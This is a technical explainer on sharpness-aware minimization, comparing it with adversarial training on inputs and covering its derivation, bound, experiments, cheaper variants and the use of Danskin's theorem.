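# Sharpness-aware minimization as adversarial training on the weights

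## Background: perturbing the inputs and perturbing the weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method for training neural networks that researchers at Google published in 2020. Ordinary training searches for weights at which the network makes small errors on its training examples. To improve accuracy on new examples, SAM searches for weights at which the training errors stay small even after the weights move a short distance in the worst direction. Adversarial training is an older method that defends against people who tamper with a network's inputs. It searches for weights that give small errors even after the worst small change to each input. Both methods minimize a maximum, which they approximate by following a gradient uphill.

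### A classifier and its loss

A classifier is a function $f_w(x)$ that takes an input $x$ and outputs a probability for each class, using weights $w$ that training adjusts. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, and $w$ may hold millions. The loss $\ell(w; x, y)$ scores the output against the correct label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training loss $L(w)$ is the average of $\ell$ over the training examples.

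Two derivatives describe how $L$ behaves near a given $w$. The gradient $g$ lists the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how quickly those slopes change. Take a toy loss with two weights, $L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1^2+4w_2^2)$. At $w=(3,-1)$ the gradient is $(3,-4)$, and the Hessian has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves four times as strongly along the second weight. For a small change $v$ the two derivatives combine in a Taylor expansion:

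$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+g^\top v+\tfrac12\,v^\top H v .$$

"Small" needs a measure. A norm ball is the set of all changes whose size, under some chosen norm, stays within a radius. With two weights, the $L_2$ ball (ordinary distance) of radius 0.1 is a disc, while the $L_\infty$ ball (largest single change) is a square in which each weight may move by up to 0.1. How far can the loss rise inside such a ball? To first order, by the radius times the dual norm of the gradient,

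$$\lVert g\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le 1} g^\top v .$$

The $L_2$ norm is its own dual. If the gradient is $g=(3,-4)$, the step of $L_2$ length $\rho$ that raises the loss most is $\rho\,(0.6,-0.8)$, which is the gradient rescaled, and the loss rises by about $5\rho$. The dual of $L_\infty$ is $L_1$, the sum of absolute values. The best step of $L_\infty$ length $\rho$ is $\rho\,(1,-1)$, which keeps only the signs of the gradient, and the loss rises by about $7\rho$. SAM normally perturbs the weights by the rescaled gradient, while the best-known attack on inputs uses the signs.

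### Worst-case inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it, often too slightly for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, introduced a cheap way of making one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x$, and moves every pixel by the full radius $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

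$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(w;x,y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each step a projection $\Pi$ brings the input back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(w;x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) combined attack and defence in one formula, of a type that dates back to Wald's work in robust optimization. An inner maximization finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ within each example's ball. An outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the robust loss, which is the average of these worst-case losses over the examples. A robust loss near zero guarantees that no permitted perturbation can raise the loss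 by much.

The guarantee depends on how well the inner maximization is solved, and nobody can solve it exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not find points with much higher loss than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated points of this kind might exist. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests.

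This is why a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated radius, so a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. A common choice is AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a comparison that shows how a defence usually lowers clean accuracy. At an $L_2$ radius of 32/255, ordinary training gave 76.0% clean accuracy and 3.4% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with $L_2$ perturbations gave 64.2% and 57.5%.

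Most of the evidence on both methods comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. The datasets are small enough to make repeated training runs practical, but a method that helps on them may not help on a language model.

### Flat minima

Interest in perturbing the weights has a different origin. The training loss of a large network has many minima, which are points where the loss is lower than everywhere nearby. At some of them the network generalizes, meaning it is accurate on new data, and at others it does not, even though the training loss is about the same. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) proposed looking for a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued that a network in a flat region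 can be specified with a few digits per weight, while one at a sharp minimum needs many. A network with a short description length, in their argument, is simple and so less likely to have memorized accidents of the training data.

Nearly two decades later Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, gave the idea its best-known evidence. They wanted to know why networks generalize worse when each training step uses a large batch of examples. They trained six networks, once with batches of 256 and once with batches of a tenth of the training set, and then measured how far the loss could rise in a small box around the final weights. The measure was

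$$100\times\frac{\max_{v} L(w+v)-L(w)}{1+L(w)},$$

where each weight $w_i$ could move by at most $0.001\,(|w_i|+1)$. For a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10 the small-batch solution scored about 29 and the large-batch solution about 707. Since both had a training loss near zero, that means a possible rise of roughly 0.3 against 7. Test accuracy was 80.0% and 77.3%. The other five networks showed the same pattern.

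Around the sharp minima, the loss rose quickly only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space in one example, and hardly changed along most other directions. Random perturbations will probably miss the steep directions, which is the practical reason to use a worst-case perturbation instead.

The experiment does not prove that flatness causes good generalization. Sharpness and test accuracy moved together when the batch size changed, but other things changed too. In the paper's appendix, random shifts, rotations and reflections of the training images raised a deeper large-batch network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 90.3%, about the same as the 89.8% of its small-batch counterpart, yet its sharpness score was still about 469. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites later work that attributes the large-batch generalization gap to too few weight updates and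 closes it by allowing more.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) also raised an objection of principle to the link between flatness and generalization, which it called a "standing hypothesis". *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2020) summarizes the argument that many settings of the weights compute the same function, so under some definitions of flatness one can turn a flat minimum into an equivalent sharp one. Zheng and colleagues still accepted the hypothesis as a working guide, as did most people who then built training methods on it.

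### The two objectives

The same appendix by Keskar and colleagues holds both halves of the parallel, four years early. They wrote down the problem of minimizing the worst loss within a ball around the weights, and dismissed it as too expensive, since each iteration would mean solving a large optimization problem of its own. They also tried adversarial training on inputs, as a possible cure for poor generalization, and found no benefit. In 2020 Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made the weight version affordable by replacing the exact inner maximum with a single gradient step. Next to the objective of adversarial training, theirs looks like this, apart from a standard penalty on large weights:

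$$\text{Adversarial training:}\quad \min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell(w;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

$$\text{SAM:}\quad \min_w\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \ell(w+v;\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

Each maximum is taken over a set called the uncertainty set, which is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each input in adversarial training and a ball of radius $\rho$ around the weights in SAM. Sharpness is the maximum in the SAM objective minus $L(w)$.

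| | Adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Thing perturbed | Each input $x_i$, by $\delta_i$ | The weights $w$, by $v$ |
| Radius | $\epsilon$, for example 8/255 per colour value ($L_\infty$) | $\rho$, for example 0.05 over all weights together ($L_2$) |
| Who shares the perturbation | Nobody: each example has its own | All examples in the objective; in practice, those in one batch or part of a batch |
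| One-step solution | $\epsilon$ times the sign of the input gradient | $\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| Goal | Robustness to an attacker | Generalization to new, unmodified data |
| Perturbation at test time | Yes, by the attacker | None |

The two radii are chosen differently. In adversarial training, $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker is assumed to be able to change the input. For images, researchers try to choose the permitted changes so that the picture still looks the same to a person, and a larger $\epsilon$ means defending against a stronger attacker. SAM assumes no attacker, so Foret and colleagues chose $\rho$ by trying six values between 0.01 and 0.5 and keeping whichever gave the best accuracy on held-out data; 0.05 was a solid default. A network trained with SAM could be quite fragile to changes in its weights and still count as a success if it classified new images well.

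The maximum is also inside the average for inputs but outside it for weights, so a single $v$ has to raise the average loss over the examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, compare this with giving each example its own weight perturbation. The average of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average, so separate perturbations make a stronger adversary, but they need $2N$ forward and $2N$ backward passes for a batch of $N$ examples, while a shared perturbation needs two of each. The literature is inconsistent about where the maximum goes. Zhang and colleagues put it inside the average to bring out the symmetry with adversarial training, but Foret and colleagues mostly do not compute that version of SAM.

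### Four versions in one year

SAM was one of at least four papers that arrived at worst-case weight perturbation in 2020, and they wanted it for different things.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, by Wu and colleagues, came first, in April 2020. It addressed a weakness of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with the radius of 8/255 given in the table, an adversarially trained network reached 84% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43% on test images. Wu and colleagues call this difference the robust generalization gap. To narrow it, they perturbed the weights as well as the inputs, a method they call adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

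In June 2020, Sun, Zhang and colleagues published *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, which treated changes to the weights as a problem in itself. They measured the largest rise in loss that a small "parameter corruption" can cause. Weights can change after training because an attacker may flip bits in memory, compression rounds the numbers, and hardware that stores them physically can deteriorate. In one test, a ResNet-34, a common image network, classified 94.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Moving every weight by 0.001 in a random direction made no visible difference, but moving every weight by the same amount along the sign of the gradient cut accuracy to 36.1%.

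By its December revision, the paper also included a training method that mixes the ordinary loss with the loss at the corrupted weights. On CIFAR-10, this method raised the accuracy of the intact network from 94.3% to 96.1%, and accuracy under a gradient-based corruption of $L_2$ size 0.2 from 71.4% to 87.9%. The last row of the table would therefore be different for Sun and colleagues, because in their setting somebody or something may perturb the weights at test time.

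Foret and colleagues followed in October, aiming to improve generalization. They motivated SAM by a bound: with high probability, and under some technical conditions, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within radius $\rho$ of the weights, plus a term that grows with $\lVert w\rVert_2^2/\rho^2$. In their experiments, SAM reduced a wide residual network's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. The comparison was fair because each SAM update needs two gradient computations and they let the ordinary runs train for twice as long.

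Zheng and colleagues posted nearly the same objective that month, also for generalization, and describe the two discoveries as independent. Their inner maximization may take several steps, and they say outright that no perturbation applies at test time. They also worked out when the worst-case objective picks a different minimum from ordinary training. Suppose that near a minimum the loss has the shape of an upside-down bell curve with depth $A$ below a plateau of height $C$, and with width $\sigma$ in its narrowest direction. At the bottom the loss is $C-A$, and the worst loss within radius $\rho$ of the bottom is

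$$C-A\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\rho^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For $C=1$ and $\rho=1$, a narrow minimum with $A=1$ and $\sigma=1$ has a loss of 0 at the bottom and 0.39 in the worst case. A wider one with $A=0.9$ and $\sigma=3$ has a loss of 0.10 at the bottom and 0.15 in the worst case. Minimizing the ordinary loss therefore selects the narrow minimum, while minimizing the worst-case loss selects the wide one. Real loss surfaces match the bell shape only approximately, and only close to the minimum, but the formula shows that the width in the narrowest direction is the one that matters, so a minimum that is broad in a million directions and narrow in one counts as narrow.

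## How one step of sharpness-aware minimization is computed

The worst loss within radius $\rho$ has a formula for a bell-shaped minimum but not for a real network, so Foret and colleagues approximate the worst perturbation with a single gradient step.

### The worst perturbation of a linear loss

Sharpness-aware minimization approximates the loss near $w$ by the linear function $L(w)+g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gradient at $w$, and finds the $v$ that maximizes $g^\top v$ subject to $\lVert v\rVert_p\le\rho$. The $p$-norm $\lVert v\rVert_p=(\sum_i|v_i|^p)^{1/p}$ covers the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms.

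The dual of the $p$-norm is the $q$-norm with $1/p+1/q=1$, and the perturbation that achieves the largest first-order rise, $\rho\lVert g\rVert_q$, is

$$v_i=\rho\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

For the gradient $g=(3,4)$ the formula gives:

| $p$ | $q$ | $\lVert g\rVert_q$ | Perturbation $v$ | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | $(0.6\rho,\ 0.8\rho)$ | $5\rho$ |
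| $\infty$ | 1 | 7 | $(\rho,\ \rho)$ | $7\rho$ |
| 1 | $\infty$ | 4 | $(0,\ \rho)$ | $4\rho$ |

At $p=\infty$ the exponent $q-1$ is zero, so only the signs of the gradient remain, and the step is the FGSM rule applied to weights instead of pixels. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, so 3/4 raised to that exponent goes to zero and the whole budget goes to the weight with the largest gradient.

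The same $\rho$ allows much larger perturbations at $p=\infty$, so the larger rise in loss there does not make it the better choice. In a network with a million weights, the sign perturbation has a Euclidean length of $1000\rho$. Comparing norms therefore requires choosing a new radius for each.

### The update

The next step is to compute the gradient again at $w+v$. This SAM gradient replaces $g$ in the update of $w$. The perturbation $v$ depends on $w$, but Foret and colleagues hold it fixed and leave out the extra term that this dependence would add to the gradient.

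At $w=(3,1)$, the gradient of the toy loss $L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1^2+4w_2^2)$ is $(3,4)$. With $p=2$ and $\rho=0.05$, the perturbation is $(0.03,0.04)$, and the gradient at the perturbed point is $(3.03,4.16)$. This is 1% larger than the ordinary gradient along the first weight and 4% larger along the second, where the loss curves four times as strongly. With a learning rate of 0.1, SAM moves the weights to $(2.697,0.584)$, and ordinary gradient descent moves them to $(2.7,0.6)$. This loss has a single minimum, so the difference hardly matters. On a surface with many minima, such small differences can add up over thousands of steps and lead to a different minimum.

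A complete update with $p=2$ runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the batch's loss at $w$.
3. Add $v=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ to the weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at $w+v$.
5. Subtract $v$, which restores the original $w$.
6. Update $w$ with the gradient from step 4, using any standard optimizer such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam.

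Steps 2 and 4 must use the same batch. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) found in *SAMPa* that SAM may do worse than the optimizer it is built on when the two steps use different batches. When a batch is split across several processors, Foret and colleagues let each processor compute its own $v$ from its part of the batch, which improved the results.

Steps 2 and 4 each take a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the other steps take little time. Step 4 cannot start until step 2 is finished, so an extra processor does not help by itself. A SAM update therefore takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

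### The bound behind the objective

The bound with which Foret and colleagues motivated SAM has a precise form. Let $L_{\mathcal D}(w)$ be the expected loss on a new example, $n$ the number of training examples and $k$ the number of weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\le\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}L(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}{\rho^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{k}}\Big)^2\Big)+4\log\frac n\delta+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}}$$

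where $\tilde O(1)$ stands for smaller logarithmic terms. The exact form of the square root depends heavily on the details of the proof, so in the training objective they put the usual penalty on large weights in its place.

The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss of a network whose weights are drawn at random. The bound involves two probability distributions over weights. The first must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and in this proof it is a Gaussian centred on zero. The second, which may depend on the data, is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w$, so drawing from it amounts to adding random noise to the trained network. The noisy network's average loss on new data exceeds its average training loss by at most a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. For these Gaussians, that distance depends on the size of $w$ relative to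 the noise.

This inequality does not yet cover $w$ itself. Foret and colleagues therefore assume that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not, on average, lower the loss on new data. They expect this to hold for a finished network but not for every $w$. They then replace the average training loss under noise with the maximum over the ball. The inequality remains valid because noise of a suitable scale almost always stays inside the ball, and an average cannot exceed a maximum.

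The bound also becomes much looser. Suppose that one direction out of a million has positive curvature at a minimum and the others have none. The worst perturbation of length $\rho$ then raises the loss a million times as much as a random perturbation of the same length does on average. The theorem would justify training with random noise at least as well as training with SAM.

The square root is also a problem. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, it comes to about 3.7 even if $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is no larger than $\rho$, and in practice the norm is far larger. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a network of this size.

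Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested whether the bound at least ranks training methods correctly. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random perturbations, with one worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, and with a separate worst-case perturbation for each batch of 128. Only the per-batch method improved test error substantially, though its bound would be the loosest of the three. They conclude that the bound does not explain SAM's success. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a later bound that uses the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian instead of the maximum, but it relies on the same assumption about Gaussian noise.

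### The original experiments

The case for SAM is therefore experimental. In runs with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations, SAM cut a wide residual network's error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. In both comparisons, the ordinary runs could train for twice as long. The gain was smaller where other techniques already limited overfitting. For a PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, a strong regularizer, SAM cut CIFAR-100 error only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

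On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, SAM reduced the error of a ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%. Ordinary training reached its lowest error after 200 epochs (passes through the training data), and the error then rose to 20.9% by 400. SAM's 18.4% was measured at 400 epochs, when its error was still falling slightly. The gain is smaller but still clear when both methods use about the same amount of computation, since 100 epochs of SAM take about as much as 200 ordinary ones and gave an error of 19.2%.

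SAM improved accuracy most when some of the training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels flipped at random, a ResNet-32 reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test images after ordinary training and 93.4% after SAM. With 80% flipped, the figures were 26.2% and 77.9%.

Foret and colleagues also checked that SAM finds flatter minima. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. If the gradient is zero, a perturbation of length 0.05 along the sharpest direction raises the loss by about 0.03 for the network trained without SAM and 0.001 for the one trained with it.

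SAM lowers curvature, as its designers intended, but that may not be why it improves accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a network trained by SAM with large batches was flatter than one trained by SGD with small batches, but had a higher error on CIFAR-10 (6.8% against 6.2%).

To compare norms, Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with $p=2$, with $p=\infty$ and with random perturbations of fixed length. The $p=2$ version was the most accurate, and both worst-case versions beat the random one. The researchers did not try $p=1$, which would perturb a single weight. Most later work has kept $p=2$ as the default, but one network on one dataset is weak evidence for it. The evidence that worst-case perturbations work better than random ones is stronger, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same on two datasets.

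### Recent uses

Some of the work from 2026 uses SAM to prepare a network for changes that its own developers will make to the weights after training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied it to language models. Developers usually train such a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning moves the weights, and the model loses some of its earlier abilities. If the move is $\Delta$ and the gradient of the original loss is close to zero, that loss rises by about

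$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

so less curvature along $\Delta$ should mean less forgetting.

Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments), and trained it on 50 billion more, once with the standard recipe and once with SAM at $\rho=0.05$. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version averaged slightly lower on benchmarks, 42.9 against 43.2. They then fine-tuned both versions until the two did equally well on the new task. The SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 35% less on Tülu-3, a set of instructions, but showed no benefit on MusicPile, a music dataset. When the weights were compressed to 4 bits each, the SAM version lost 40% less performance.

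In smaller models, the curvature along $\Delta$ was also lower after SAM, as it should be if the explanation is correct. But raising the learning rate, or shortening the final phase in which it falls, gave similar benefits without computing a second gradient. A developer who can retrain from the start might try those first.

Pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, is another such change. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) use a variant of SAM while removing 80% to 90% of an image network's weights. As pruning continues, a fixed radius is spread over fewer weights, and the average perturbation, counting deleted weights as zero, shrinks. They compensate by dividing $\rho$ by $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of weights removed, which roughly triples the radius at 90%. Together with a new rule for choosing which weights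 to delete, this gave higher accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, than the pruning methods they compared it with.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies sharpness-aware minimization to direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models on people's choices between answers. It perturbs the model's output scores.

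### Avoiding the second pass

Doubling the computation needed for training is hard to justify for a large model, and the simplest remedy is to use SAM for only some updates. Watts and colleagues used it only for the last 10% of training in a model with 60 million weights, which kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation instead of about 100%. SS-SAM applies SAM at random, with a new draw before each update, and AE-SAM applies it depending on the local shape of the loss.

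Other methods reduce the computation in each update. As *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) describes them, ESAM uses a subset of the examples and a random subset of the weights, which cuts SAM's computation by about half. S2-SAM estimates the gradient at $w+v$ from a Taylor expansion at $w$. Momentum-SAM (MSAM) perturbs the weights along the optimizer's momentum, a running average of past gradients that is already in memory.

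Xie and colleagues tried perturbing the weights with the SAM gradient from the previous update, and the result was worse than plain SGD. That gradient was computed uphill from the old weights, while the new weights lie downhill from them, so it poorly approximates the gradient at the new weights. Their method, SAMPa, still computes both gradients, but does so in parallel on two processors. While one processor computes the SAM gradient for the current batch, the other estimates the next weights and computes the next batch's perturbation there. The amount of computation stays the same, but the time falls by up to half if communication between the processors is fast.

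Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, do without a gradient for the perturbation altogether. Their method keeps a moving average $\bar w$ of the weights, which after each update becomes $0.99\,\bar w+0.01\,w$. The perturbation points from the average towards the current weights:

$$v=\rho\,\frac{w-\bar w}{\lVert w-\bar w\rVert_2}.$$

The method evaluates the gradient at $\bar w+v$, uses it to update $w$, and keeps $\bar w$ as the final network. Ratchatorn and Tanaka call the direction of $v$ a softer substitute for the worst case because they regard the current weights as less stable than their average. The formula does not ensure that the loss rises along this direction.

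They compared it with several alternatives, training each for the same number of epochs. The table gives some of their test accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Backward passes per update | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 81.5 | 77.2 | 69.2 |
| SAM | 2 | 84.1 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| SS-SAM | 1.5 on average | 83.0 | 79.9 | 69.6 |
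| AE-SAM | between 1 and 2 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 72.1 |
| MSAM | 1 | 82.3 | 78.2 | 71.6 |
| Moving average only | 1 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 71.0 |
| EMASAM | 1 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 72.0 |

EMASAM beats SAM in two of the three columns with about half the computation, but much of its lead on the ResNet-50 comes from the averaging. A moving average with no perturbation reaches 81.5% there, two points above SAM, which was run without averaging. Ratchatorn and Tanaka also chose EMASAM's radius on that network and dataset but ran SAM with the default of 0.05, although Foret and colleagues had found 0.1 better for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. The direction of the perturbation matters, since replacing it with a random one lowered accuracy on the ResNet-50 to 74.9%, below ordinary training.

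## Danskin's theorem and the derivative that the method leaves out

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial training both hold the perturbation fixed when they differentiate the loss, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s on how to differentiate a maximum, justifies this shortcut when the perturbation is exactly the worst one. SAM uses a one-step approximation of the worst perturbation, so its use of the shortcut needs another justification.

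### Differentiating a maximum

Let $\Phi(w,u)$ be a loss that depends on the weights $w$ and on a perturbation $u$ from an uncertainty set $U$, and let $F(w)=\max_{u\in U}\Phi(w,u)$ be the worst-case loss. In adversarial training on a single example, $\Phi$ is $\ell(w;x+u,y)$. In SAM it is $L(w+u)$. The theorem has two conditions:

- The set $U$ is compact (closed and bounded) and does not change with $w$.
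- The loss $\Phi$ is continuous and has a gradient $\nabla_w\Phi(w,u)$ that varies continuously with both $w$ and $u$.

Under these conditions $F$ has a slope in every direction $d$, even where it has no gradient:

$$F'(w;d)=\max_{u\in U^*(w)} d^\top\nabla_w\Phi(w,u),$$

where $U^*(w)$ is the set of all worst perturbations at $w$. If there is only one, $u^*$, then $F$ has an ordinary gradient, $\nabla F(w)=\nabla_w\Phi(w,u^*)$. Computing it takes one gradient at the worst point, with $u^*$ treated as a constant.

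A norm ball of fixed radius meets the first condition. The box that Keskar and colleagues used to measure sharpness does not, because its sides grow with the weights. Some later variants of SAM also fail the condition because they use regions that depend on the weights.

Most image networks break the second condition because their rectified linear units (ReLUs) put kinks in the loss. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training will practically never hit one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires at least one exact maximizer. The paper gives a one-dimensional example in which a good but not optimal perturbation produces a gradient of zero, so training stops even though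 the worst-case loss could still fall.

### Why an exact maximizer can stay fixed

For SAM's $L_2$ ball there is a short geometric argument. Suppose that the worst perturbation $v^*$ is unique and moves smoothly as $w$ changes. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla F(w)=\nabla L(w+v^*)+\Big(\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla L(w+v^*),$$

and the second term turns out to be zero. If $v^*$ is inside the ball, the gradient at $w+v^*$ is zero, as at any interior maximum. If $v^*$ is on the surface, the gradient there must point straight outwards, because with any sideways component the loss could rise further along the surface. So $\nabla L(w+v^*)=\lambda v^*$ for some $\lambda\ge0$. A small change in $w$ makes $v^*$ slide along the surface, at right angles to this gradient, and to first order the slide does not change the loss.

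The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore also parallel to $v^*$, so gradient descent on $F$ moves the weights directly away from the worst point in the ball.

### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify training on adversarial inputs, and they added a corollary for cases where several inputs tie for the highest loss. They claimed that if the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is not zero at any one of these inputs, a small enough step in the opposite direction of that gradient lowers the robust loss.

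Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. The original proof takes the gradient $h$ at one maximizer and correctly shows that the robust loss rises along $h$, with slope at least $\lVert h\rVert_2^2$. It then concludes that the loss falls along $-h$. That would follow if the robust loss were smooth, but a maximum of smooth functions can have a kink, where the loss may rise in both directions.

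Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) gives an example with a single weight $w$. The loss is $w\delta$, with $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|w|$. At $w=0$, every $\delta$ maximizes the loss. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, and a step against this gradient raises $|w|$.

The same thing happens with weight perturbations at the bottom of a bowl. Take $L(w)=\tfrac12hw^2$ with one weight and curvature $h$. At $w=0$ the perturbations $+\rho$ and $-\rho$ are equally bad, and the worst-case loss is

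$$F(w)=\tfrac12h\,(|w|+\rho)^2 .$$

The gradient at $+\rho$ is $h\rho$. With $h=4$, $\rho=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves the weight from 0 to $-0.04$, and the worst-case loss rises from 0.020 to 0.039. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but doesn't remove it. Choosing $-\rho$ moves the weight to $0.04$ instead, with the same rise in loss, so a method that keeps picking one of the two will jump back and forth across the minimum.

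The minimum of $F$ is at $w=0$, so no step from there could have lowered it. With a second weight, the gradient step can raise the worst case even where another step would lower it. Suppose the loss is $3\delta w_1+w_2$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, so the worst case is $3|w_1|+w_2$. At $w_1=0$, choosing $\delta=1$ gives the gradient $(3,1)$. A step of $-\eta\,(3,1)$ raises the worst case by $8\eta$, while lowering $w_2$ alone would have reduced it. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a near tie causes almost the same problem. At $w_1=0.01$ the maximizer is unique and the theorem applies, yet the step lowers the worst case only if $\eta$ is below 0.0075.

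According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the problem in a network is that a step can make it less sensitive to one adversarial version of an example but more sensitive to another. Latorre and colleagues therefore compute many maximizers for each example and look for a direction that lowers the loss at all of them. In the example above, averaging the gradients for $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ gives $(0,1)$, which works for both.

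It is less clear whether this matters for real networks. Latorre and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth units and no batch normalization (which rescales each layer's outputs using statistics of the batch), it gained robustness faster than PGD training early in training and was more stable. PGD training still did better in networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, the usual kind, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher tells his students that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

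PGD does not find exact maximizers either. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, and justifies the method by the trained networks' robustness in tests. Mądry and colleagues try to make the theorem apply by shrinking the set of allowed perturbations until the local maximum that PGD found is the global one. This gives the gradient of the maximum loss over the smaller set, but an attacker can use the whole set. Their better evidence is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

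### The term that SAM drops

SAM's perturbation $v=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, so it generally differs from $v^*$. The one-step loss $L(w+v)$, computed with this $v$, is therefore a different function from the worst-case loss $F(w)$ and is never larger than it. Tiwary and Aananth (2024) stress the same distinction in *1st-Order Magic*, which they take from earlier work by Wen, Ma and Li.

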